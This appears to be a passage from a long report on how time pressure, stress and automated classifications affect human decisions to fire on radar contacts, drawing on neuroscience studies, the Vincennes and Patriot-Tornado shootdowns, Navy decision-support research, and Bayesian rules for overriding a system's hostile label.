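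Their task resembles the officer's choice more closely than most, because participants could also choose not to respond. Their average response bias moved from 0.05 under accuracy instructions to −0.71 under speed instructions, on a scale where zero is neutral and negative values mean a readiness to report motion that may not be there. The pre-SMA was about as active when people responded to motion that wasn't there as when they detected it correctly, which fits an urge to act that does not depend on the evidence. Urgency pushes a person choosing between two buttons towards both, but when the choice is between firing and doing nothing, it may push mainly towards firing.

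### The pathway that releases or holds back a response

The frontal cortex influences when a person responds partly through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. By default, the basal ganglia inhibit the areas of cortex that prepare decisions and movements. Signals from the cortex enter the basal ganglia through the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus, which Tewari, Jog and Jog (2016) review in *The Striatum and Subthalamic Nucleus as Independent and Collaborative Structures*.

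The first is the striatum. When the pre-SMA and other frontal areas activate it, a direct pathway reduces the inhibition, the cortex becomes more active and a response comes sooner. The second is the subthalamic nucleus, which strengthens the inhibition and delays the response. Signals can reach it by an indirect route through the striatum or by a faster "hyperdirect" route straight from the cortex. The indirect route seems to restrain particular actions, while the hyperdirect route can stop all movement at once. Tewari and colleagues write that researchers currently think the striatum lowers the decision threshold in accumulation models and the subthalamic nucleus raises it.

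Herz, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks*, recorded from the subthalamic nucleus in 11 people with Parkinson's disease, a few days after surgeons implanted their electrodes. The patients judged moving dots after a cue that read "Fast!" or "Accurate!". They took 1.15 seconds on average to answer after "Fast!" and 1.31 seconds after "Accurate!". Their accuracy was 83.9 percent after "Fast!" and 85.7 percent after "Accurate!", a difference that could be due to chance. Eighteen healthy people of similar age showed the same pattern.

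Two signals in the subthalamic nucleus predicted how much evidence a patient would require on a given trial:

- Activity at 13 to 30 cycles a second dropped between 150 and 400 milliseconds after the dots appeared. The drop was larger after the "Fast!" cue, and a larger drop predicted a lower threshold after either cue.
- Activity at 2 to 8 cycles a second rose in the last three-quarters of a second before the response. A larger rise predicted a higher threshold, but only after the "Accurate!" cue.

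The two signals varied independently from trial to trial. The first appeared to involve connections with the motor cortex and the second connections with the prefrontal cortex, though scalp electrodes cannot establish the exact source. Herz and colleagues suggest that haste and caution depend on separate mechanisms. If so, a person who responds hastily may be failing to hold back rather than feeling more urgency, and response time alone would not distinguish the two.

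In *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016) tested the effects of stimulating the nucleus directly. Twelve patients did a moving-dots task once with stimulation on and once with it off, and 12 healthy people did it twice without stimulation. Researchers believe this stimulation reduces activity in the nucleus, so it should weaken the brake.

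| | Speed instructions: time | Speed instructions: errors | Accuracy instructions: time | Accuracy instructions: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients, stimulation on** | 485 ms | 11.9% | 602 ms | 3.6% |
| **Patients, stimulation off** | 671 ms | 7.8% | 705 ms | 4.5% |
| **Healthy people, first session** | 402 ms | 6.7% | 463 ms | 2.6% |
| **Healthy people, second session** | 405 ms | 4.3% | 462 ms | 2.5% |

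Under speed instructions, stimulation made the patients 185 milliseconds faster, partly because of a lower threshold, according to the fitted model. Under accuracy instructions, stimulation had no reliable effect on the threshold. The rise in errors is less certain, because healthy people also made more errors under speed instructions in one session than in the other, and the patients' increase did not differ significantly from theirs. Stimulation also relieved the patients' movement symptoms, and in the model some of the time saved came from processes outside the decision, such as moving the finger.

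Pote and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Green and colleagues that got a different result. When the difficulty of the dots varied, stimulation mainly affected choices made under accuracy instructions. A recent animal study, *A forebrain hub for cautious actions via the midbrain*, varied how long animals had to avoid a threat and links errors in urgent decisions to higher activity in the subthalamic nucleus beforehand. If the nucleus were only a brake, more activity should have made the animals more careful.

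### A lower threshold and a fixed threshold

Some of these studies report that speed pressure lowers the threshold, and others that the threshold stays fixed, but they are mostly describing the same change measured in different ways. The Herz and Pote teams estimated the threshold by fitting a model to choices and response times, so their figure is the amount of evidence a person required. The Hanks, Murphy and Steinemann teams measured the total activity at the moment of commitment, which includes both evidence and urgency.

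Let B be the fixed level that activity must reach, x the accumulated evidence for an answer and u(t) the urgency at time t. The person commits when

x + u(t) = B

so the evidence needed is B − u(t). Suppose B is 2, in the units of the earlier worked example. If urgency supplies 1 from the start, the evidence has to supply only the other 1. Errors rise from 1.8 to 11.9 percent, exactly as if the person had lowered the threshold from 2 to 1.

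Urgency that grows during a decision has the same effect as a falling threshold. If the threshold is 2 and urgency starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 a second, the person needs 1.5 units of evidence at first and 1 unit after one second. After three seconds the person needs none, so the answer is a guess. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) gives the usual explanation for such a decline, which is that taking longer is itself a disadvantage.

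The equivalence holds only if urgency adds equally to both answers. If it added to only one, it would act like a biased starting point. A rise in gain multiplies activity instead of adding to it, so doubling the gain halves the evidence needed to reach B. The recordings show activity for both answers rising together, which gain alone would not produce in a simple accumulation model. To reproduce that rise, Murphy and colleagues had to simulate cells that excited themselves more strongly than they inhibited each other.

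Hanks and colleagues suggest that the brain works this way because the structures that trigger a movement then have to detect only one level of activity, however hurried the animal is. Ivanoff and colleagues are the main exception, since they argue that the threshold itself changes in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Yet when they summed background and evidence-related activity, the total at the time of the response did not differ between speed and accuracy instructions in either region. Their case for a changing threshold depends on the correlations across 13 people.

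The distinction makes little difference to someone designing a review, because both descriptions predict the same errors at the same times. A reviewer could not tell from a console's response records which description was correct.

### Acute stress

Acute stress is the body's short-term reaction to a threat or a heavy demand, and it can occur without time pressure. A planner working through the night after a missile strike may be badly stressed but have hours to decide. People can also be under time pressure when little is at stake, as Murphy's participants were when they hurried to avoid losing five cents. Giving people longer removes time pressure but may not reduce their stress.

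Within seconds of a stressful event, the heart beats faster, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the locus coeruleus releases more noradrenaline in the brain. Cortisol, another adrenal hormone, rises more slowly, over minutes, and usually peaks 20 to 40 minutes after the event begins. An officer with twenty seconds to respond to a sudden alert will decide before the alert can change their cortisol much, but their cortisol might still be affected by an attack half an hour earlier.

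Noradrenaline is the most likely link between stress and urgency, since the pupil studies implicate the same brainstem system. But general arousal does not explain the effect of a deadline. When Murphy and colleagues compared trials with the same pupil size before the dots moved, accuracy still fell much more steeply with response time under a deadline. Their participants faced no threat, so the experiment measured only mild arousal.

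Arnsten (2009), in *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function*, reviews how stress affects the prefrontal cortex, drawing largely on research on animals. Moderate amounts of noradrenaline help the prefrontal cortex keep information in mind. The high levels of noradrenaline and dopamine that accompany uncontrollable stress impair its function, and behaviour shifts towards faster, more habitual responses. Prefrontal function therefore follows an inverted U as arousal rises, so a person who is drowsy on a quiet watch could perform better with somewhat more arousal.

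*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), a meta-analysis of many human experiments, found that on average stress impaired working memory, which is the ability to hold and use information for a short time, and the ability to switch between tasks or rules. Stress also made people worse at ignoring distracting information but better at stopping themselves from making a response. The effects of stress differed from those of giving people cortisol, so a high cortisol reading is a poor substitute for measuring how someone performs.

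Starcke and Brand (2016) found in *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty* that stress had a small average effect on decisions with uncertain outcomes. Stress made people seek rewards and take risks more readily, which led to worse decisions in tasks where that was a bad strategy. There was no effect in other tasks.

These averages are a reason to look for problems with working memory and switching in a stressed crew. An officer needs working memory to follow several contacts, and needs to be able to switch to abandon the idea that a contact is hostile. But laboratory studies often create stress by having people give a speech to a panel or hold a hand in ice water, and the improvement in stopping was measured with button presses. The results therefore don't show how well a trained officer under missile attack would hold fire.

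### From brain recordings to a number of seconds

Brain recordings suggest that hurried people commit on less evidence because a signal unrelated to the evidence brings neural activity closer to the level that triggers a response. Findings from several methods in two species are consistent on this point, but less so on where the signal comes from and how the brain processes the evidence under time pressure.

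Designers cannot use these results to set a minimum review time for another task, because no general rule relates seconds saved to errors made. Murphy's participants lost nine percentage points of accuracy when they answered half a second sooner, but that figure depends on the difficulty of the dots, which the experimenters had adjusted for each person so that accuracy under the deadline would be around 75 percent. With easier dots, the same deadline would have reduced accuracy less. The patients in Herz's experiment answered 160 milliseconds sooner with no measurable loss of accuracy.

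Most of the decisions also concerned one visible feature, so the experiments don't show how long an officer needs to ask a colleague or recall the rules of engagement. The results were averages over hundreds of trials, which is one reason it is hard to monitor an operator's brain during a single decision.

The results are more useful for deciding what to test. If doing nothing counts as a decision, a test should count unnecessary actions separately from missed threats. It should also ask people how confident they are instead of assuming that a quick answer is a confident one. *Effective connectivity predicts distributed neural coding of perceptual decision confidence* (Asadpour and Wong-Lin, 2025) found that the network of brain areas distinguishing fast from slow answers differed from the one distinguishing high from low confidence, although the study did not impose time pressure.

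## How experienced people decide fast, and two air-defence errors

In the dots experiments, the researchers fix the possible answers in advance, but an air-defence officer first has to work out what kind of situation a contact presents. The American psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced people do this in real emergencies. His model helps explain two errors that official investigators reconstructed. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado.

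### Recognition-primed decisions

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average. Klein had expected them to weigh a favourite option against one alternative, but most said they had not compared options at all. The team picked 156 decisions out of the commanders' accounts, and about four in five fitted a pattern that Klein called recognition-primed decision-making:

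1. The person recognises the situation as a familiar kind. They then know which cues matter, what should happen next and what they can realistically achieve.
2. One action that usually works in such situations comes to mind.
3. The person imagines carrying it out and looks for what could go wrong.
4. If they find no problem, they act. If they find one, they adjust the action, or drop it and consider the next one that comes to mind.

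Suppose an officer sees a contact leave a hostile coast, low and fast, and recognises a missile attack. The officer thinks of launching an interceptor, imagines the launch, and realises that a friendly helicopter is in the way. The officer orders the helicopter to turn, then fires. In the quickest decisions, people skip the imagining and act as soon as they recognise the situation.

Recognition also creates expectations, which can reveal a mistake. An officer who expects a contact to dive and sees it climb should doubt the first impression and look again. People do this in the model, but they may not in practice.

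Klein's team developed its interviews into a technique called the critical decision method. The interviewer asks someone to recall a difficult incident, builds a timeline with them, and goes back over each decision to ask what they noticed and considered. Researchers can use the method to study decisions that no laboratory could stage, but they have to rely on people's memories. People may forget an option they dismissed in half a second, or give reasons they worked out afterwards.

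In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester during the 1991 Gulf War. The officer saw a radar contact leave the Kuwaiti coast on a route that American aircraft used to return to their carriers. He felt almost at once that it was a missile, and the ship shot it down. It was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The officer believed he had recognised it by its acceleration, but the recordings showed a steady speed. An analyst later suggested that the missile had seemed faster because it flew lower than the aircraft and so emerged from the radar clutter farther from the coast.

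Interviews also cannot show how often recognition is correct, or whether the commanders would have done better by comparing options, because the commanders were recalling selected incidents and nobody could rerun a fire with a different decision. Klein and other colleagues later asked chess players to think aloud, and found that the first move they considered was usually much better than a random legal move. This supports the second step of the model, but chess players learn from thousands of games with clear results.

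### When fast intuition deserves trust

Klein had mostly studied expert intuition that worked, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied intuition that failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have learned those regularities through long practice with good feedback. They gave poker and warfare as examples of environments that are regular but still uncertain. They also warned that people can feel confident in their intuitions even when neither condition holds.

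A crew that practises intercepting missiles in a simulator can meet both conditions, because the simulated missiles behave consistently and the crew learns the result of every run. But those lessons may not carry over to real traffic. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) describes an exercise off the Philippines two months before the shootdown. The Vincennes's crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, and relied mainly on an encrypted signal that friendly military aircraft send. Neither attackers nor airliners send that signal, so the exercise gave the crew little practice in telling them apart.

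Crews get much poorer feedback when they identify aircraft in live operations. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. If a challenged aircraft turns away, the ship's crew rarely learns whether the pilot had meant to attack. The cues are also less reliable, because an enemy can imitate civilian behaviour. According to Fogarty, US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft follow commercial routes and use the same type of identification code as airliners.

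People may learn even less from approving targets on land. A damage report may confirm within hours that a bomb hit the building, while nobody establishes who was inside. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals can be expert in some parts of their job and not in others. An officer may therefore read a radar track expertly but have no sound basis for judging the pilot's intentions.

Psychologists disagree about whether recognition and careful checking belong to separate mental systems. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the division into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2. Melnikoff and Bargh objected in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that these features don't reliably occur together, since a process can, for instance, be unconscious and still serve a deliberate goal. Evans and Stanovich had already defended a narrower version, in which the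 two types of thinking are defined by whether they need working memory and often, but not always, differ in speed. Klein's model combines quick recognition with deliberate imagining. Whether or not there are two distinct types of thinking, a fast judgement can be right and a slow one wrong, so giving people time to think does not ensure that they will correct a first impression.

### The Vincennes, minute by minute

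On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with small Iranian boats in the southern Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, displays and weapon control. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship.

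Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team built a timeline by comparing the crew's testimony with recordings of the radar data and of many of the operators' button presses. The times below are in UTC, and the distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | An operator labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
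| 06:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 ft | The ship began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | The captain sought permission to fire at 20 miles; an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 ft | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, the captain began to hear that the aircraft was descending |
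| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile left the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The missile hit, and all 290 people on board died |

The first error concerned the aircraft's identity. An aircraft's transponder answers radar signals with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, while Mode II is military. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, 6760, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His display picked up replies from whatever distance he set by hand, and he had left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day was carrying signals unusually far.

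The supervisor announced the code over the ship's internal circuits, and another operator tagged the contact as an F-14 on the large screens. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on air contacts, interrogated the transponder again and got only a Mode III reply, but he still believed the contact was an F-14. Several people also thought the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, but the operator there denied this.

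When an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge it. Most of his attention was on the boats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment to the floor of the operations room. Even so, he did not fire at 20 miles as he had planned, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. An F-14 could attack with its radar off, so the lack of emissions did not rule one out.

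The second error concerned altitude. The coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and repeated it whenever the circuit was free. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He later said that he had worked with these people and had no reason to doubt them. The captain turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

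That was enough time to check. The aircraft covered a mile about every nine and a half seconds. The coordinator said it was losing 1,000 feet per mile, but the recordings show that it was gaining nearly 300. Anyone who read its altitude twice, ten seconds apart, could have seen that it was climbing.

It is less clear why the coordinator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they are sure is happening. In Klein's terms, the crew recognised an attack and did not reconsider when the aircraft's climb contradicted it. Fogarty also allowed for simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out distances that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his display.

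The investigation's reviewers also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that distance could still attack. Both accepted the finding that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. The recordings can establish what the aircraft did, but no one can tell from them what the captain would have done with a correct report.

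They also show how misleading an investigation based on interviews would have been. Several crew members remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet before or when the missile struck, but it fell through that height 33 seconds after the hit. The ship's report after the engagement described the aircraft as descending, at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe's first public account similarly described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour.

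### What Aegis displayed

In their discussion of algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official investigation does not support this. Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude and recorded the right transponder code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner.

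Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that people still had to judge this. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crew members had supplied the identity labels on the screens. The first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", followed a standing order covering every contact from Iran. The second, "F-14", was a mistake. The aircraft's Mode III code, 6760, was consistent with an airliner, but a military aircraft could also have sent a Mode III code.

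The data therefore contradicted the reported dive but did not prove that the aircraft was harmless. Fogarty judged that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the system. That is a more cautious claim than saying the captain overruled a correct identification.

The display also made the altitude error harder to catch. The large screens the captain watched could show a contact's course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. He would have had to check that on a small console readout, which he normally left to operators with more training on it. After leaks from the investigation, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. Crowe said that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended changing its displays to separate crucial information from the rest and to show whether a contact was climbing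 or descending.

Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged from the transponder code that the aircraft was a commercial flight. The frigate's captain saw it at 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat to his ship. But the Sides was not in the aircraft's path or in a gun battle, so this does not show that its crew was better at identification.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

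The public record of the Tornado shootdown is less detailed. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF inquiry that had access to the aircraft's data recorder and to American witnesses. The summary gives the order of events but no minute-by-minute log of what the battery did.

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Ground crew had tested its encrypted transponder before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for a failed transponder.

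The Tornado's pilot began to descend towards the base. The Patriot battery's computer matched the aircraft's flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's screen showed a symbol for such a missile heading straight for the crew. They interrogated the aircraft's transponder, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, killing the pilot and navigator.

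In arguing for a minimum review time, Americans for Responsible Innovation states that the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and the missile's impact. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. These figures conflict, because the ten seconds include both the decision and the interceptor's flight. The crew may have used only part of the minute, but the official summary doesn't give the detection or firing times needed to check this.

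The difference matters because waiting a minute could have been enough to avoid the error. According to the inquiry, if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile.

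The crew lacked other evidence too. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link showing the wider air picture. Their equipment could check the Tornado's encrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1 signal that all coalition aircraft used. Even a Mode 1 check might have failed, depending on how much of the Tornado's transponder had lost power.

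The computer's classification was wrong because its criteria were very broad and based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. It also criticised the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes, which did not account for the Patriot batteries. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

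Two more incidents involving Patriots and friendly aircraft followed within eleven days. An American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after his instruments warned that it was tracking him, and nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews had come to trust the automation uncritically and had not trained enough to supervise it.

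### Why neither "trust it more" nor "trust it less" works

The Patriot crew's decision is a clear case of over-reliance. On the Vincennes, the crew's interpretation contradicted correct data. This is often treated as the opposite error, a wrong override, but the term fits only loosely because Aegis made no recommendation for the captain to reject.

A general instruction to trust the equipment would have made the Vincennes crew more likely to believe both the correct altitude and the mistaken F-14 label. The system recorded the altitude correctly, while the spoken reports were wrong. But the F-14 label also came from trusting the equipment, which had detected a real Mode II code that the supervisor attached to the wrong aircraft. The instruction would not have changed what the Patriot crew did, because they already trusted their system.

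Trusting the machine less would have been a poor remedy for either error, although the Tornado case seems to call for it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing better to rely on than the classification and the silent transponder. If they had simply doubted every warning, they would have held fire against real anti-radiation missiles too. On the Vincennes, less trust in the equipment would have made people even readier to believe a colleague who was shouting that the aircraft was diving.

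Both slogans call for one level of trust in a whole system, but the crews needed to judge particular pieces of information. Aegis measured altitude reliably but could not recognise an airliner. Patriot could track the Tornado accurately and still misclassify it. The useful questions were specific, such as whether the altitude readout showed a descent, or what else could explain the flight path and silent transponder.

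The two crews also needed different remedies. Several consoles on the Vincennes showed the decisive altitude, so someone had to look at it and tell the captain. The Patriot crew could have watched their screen for the full minute without learning that the aircraft was British, unless its path changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. They needed information that did not depend on the same radar track and failed transponder.

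### What the Navy tested after the Vincennes

The investigation recommended studying how combat stress affects crews on ships with complex systems. The Navy then set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace to the Vincennes and to the earlier attack on the USS Stark. An Iraqi aircraft hit the Stark, an American frigate, in 1987, and the ship had not fired in its own defence. The programme therefore had to help crews avoid shooting at airliners without making them slower to stop an attacker.

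Researchers first tested naval teams on existing displays, in simulated coastal missions with many ambiguous contacts. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that these displays did not serve experienced decision makers well. Officers mixed up contacts' numbers and sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later. Other trained crews therefore made the same kinds of errors as the Vincennes crew without being under fire.

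The team then built a prototype display around the ways experienced officers seemed to think. To support recognition, it plotted a contact's recent altitude and distance, so that an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier numbers. To support what the researchers called explanation-based reasoning, in which a person builds a story to account for ambiguous evidence, it listed the evidence for and against a possible threat and the assumptions needed to believe the threat was real. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, describes the design principles behind the prototype.

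In a small simulator experiment, experienced officers using the prototype identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. They also needed to talk less to work out what was happening. The results are encouraging, particularly because the officers did not become more passive. But the display changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the altitude plot or the list of contrary evidence contributed. Because it involved few officers, the experiment is also weak evidence about rare errors such as firing on an airliner.

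The programme's researchers studied stress exposure training, in which trainees first learn how stress is likely to affect them, then practise coping skills, and finally perform the task under gradually increasing pressure. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined the results of 37 studies of a closely related method, stress inoculation training, and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance. Most of those studies did not involve military crews. An early experiment with tactical teams found that training significantly changed their performance, but it found no conclusive effect of stress level, so it could not show that the training had protected the teams from stress.

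Another kind of training addressed the Vincennes crew's errors more directly. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson taught naval officers to build a story that explained a contact's behaviour, look for evidence that did not fit, and ask what they would have to assume to keep believing the story. The officers also learned to judge whether they had time to do this before acting. In simulated scenarios, trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations than untrained ones. An officer with this training might have taken more notice when a supposed F-14 answered only in Mode III. The method would have helped the Patriot crew less, because their screen showed little evidence that the contact was not a missile.

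The display and the training could also affect each other, since a crew might learn to depend on a list of evidence compiled by the software. Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to study the two together in the programme's final phase (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*).

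## Working out when to accept, check or override

An officer who doubts a hostile label needs to know how strong the contrary evidence must be to make holding fire the better choice. Nobody can calculate this in twenty seconds, but a designer can do it beforehand, and an investigator can use the result to judge a decision afterwards.

### How often a flagged contact is hostile

Suppose 1,000 contacts come within range of a ship and 50 of them are hostile. The software flags 95 percent of the hostile contacts, which is its hit rate, and 5 percent of the harmless ones, which is its false-alarm rate. On average, it produces these numbers:

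| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| **Not flagged** | 2.5 | 902.5 | 905 |

Half of the flagged contacts are harmless, even though the software misclassifies only 5 percent of hostile contacts and 5 percent of harmless ones. A flag is 19 times more likely for a hostile contact than for a harmless one, but harmless contacts are 19 times more common, so a flagged contact has even odds of being hostile. The first 19 is the flag's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

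A 95 percent hit rate is therefore different from 95 percent confidence. If the software is well calibrated, a "hostile" label with 94 percent confidence already allows for how rare hostile contacts are, but only in traffic like that used to calibrate the software. If the developers calibrated it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts, a 94 percent label would be right only 45 percent of the time in traffic where one contact in twenty is hostile.

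A second, independent opinion can make a large difference when people are looking for something rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one examines the patient, a positive result means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both do and both results are positive, the chance is 83.1 percent, provided their errors are independent.

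### What a human check adds

Signal detection theory describes how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of case apart. Its measure of sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence from hostile contacts and the average from harmless ones, in standard deviations of the noise. When d' is zero, the evidence from both kinds looks the same. If both kinds are equally common and both errors equally serious, the best cutoff is halfway between the averages, and the error rate is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than d'/2 standard deviations above its mean. The error rate is then 31 percent for a d' of 1 and 16 percent for a d' of 2.

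*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measured a sensitivity of 1.32 for novices and 2.31 for certified screeners. If threats were present half the time, and misses and false alarms were equally serious, these sensitivities would give error rates of about 25 and 12 percent.

Half of the 95 flagged contacts are hostile and half are harmless, so the error rates apply directly. A crew that fired at all of them would attack 47.5 harmless contacts. An officer with a d' of 1 who checked each one would attack only about 15 harmless contacts, but would also let about 15 hostile ones go. With a d' of 2, both numbers would be between seven and eight.

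Changing the software's own threshold may reduce errors at least as much as adding a human check. If the software's evidence also follows normal distributions, its d' is about 3.3, and a stricter threshold would produce about five false alarms and 11 misses among the 1,000 contacts, or 17 errors after rounding. The original threshold produces 50 errors with no human check, 32 with a checker whose d' is 1, and 18 with a checker whose d' is 2.

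Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible sensitivity of a person working with an aid that gives only yes-or-no answers:

| Person's d' | Aid's d' | Best combined d' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

Combining a person's judgment with an aid's helps most when the two are about equally good. Adding a person with a sensitivity (d') of 1 to an aid with a d' of 2 lowers the error rate only from 15.9 to 15.2 percent when the two possible states are equally likely and the two kinds of error are equally serious. Even that gain requires that the person's information be independent of the aid's and that the person give the aid exactly the right weight.

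### The override rule

Let p be the probability that a hostile label is right. Before the officer considers any other evidence, the odds that the contact is harmless are (1 − p)/p. If the officer's own evidence against the label is L times more likely when a contact is harmless than when it is hostile, the officer should raise those odds to L × (1 − p)/p.

Let k be how many times worse a wrongful attack is than a missed one, in which the ship fails to fire at a real threat. Firing has the higher expected cost when k times the odds that the contact is harmless is more than 1. The officer should therefore override when

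L > [p/(1 − p)] / k

At 94 percent confidence, the odds that the label is right are 0.94/0.06, or 15.7 to 1. If wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the officer needs evidence against the label stronger than 15.7 to 1 to justify holding fire. If a wrongful attack is ten times worse, evidence of 1.57 to 1 is enough. If it is 100 times worse, the threshold falls to 0.157 to 1, so an officer with no evidence of their own should hold fire, and should accept the label only if other evidence favours "hostile" by at least 6.4 to 1.

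Meyer and Kuchar derive the same rule for alerts, stated as the evidence needed to agree with an alert. They measure how much worse each error is than the correct response to the same contact. For a wrongful attack, this is the difference between shooting down an airliner and letting it fly on. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* notes that rules like this one, which compare a likelihood ratio with a threshold, are optimal under the classical criteria. Those criteria assume a rational decision-maker, but fatigue, workload and attitudes to risk affect people's judgements.

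An officer should also require more evidence to judge a contact hostile when the software has not flagged it. If the software has 95 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, the officer should require 361 times as much evidence for an unflagged contact as for a flagged one, whatever the base rate and the relative harm of the two kinds of error. In the example, a flagged contact is as likely to be hostile as not, so if both errors are equally harmful, the officer should follow the evidence even if it only slightly favors one side. The odds against an unflagged contact being hostile are 361 to 1. An officer with a d' of 2 who reviewed all 905 unflagged contacts would rarely see evidence strong enough to overcome those odds, and would correctly identify fewer than 0.1 hostile contacts on average. The review would be worth more if missing a threat were far worse than attacking a harmless contact.

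### Converting evidence into time

In the drift diffusion model, where v is the quality of the evidence and s the noise, the natural logarithm of L grows by 2v²/s² a second on average when the label is wrong and the officer's evidence is sound. The average time needed to justify an override is therefore

t = ln(required odds) · s²/(2v²)

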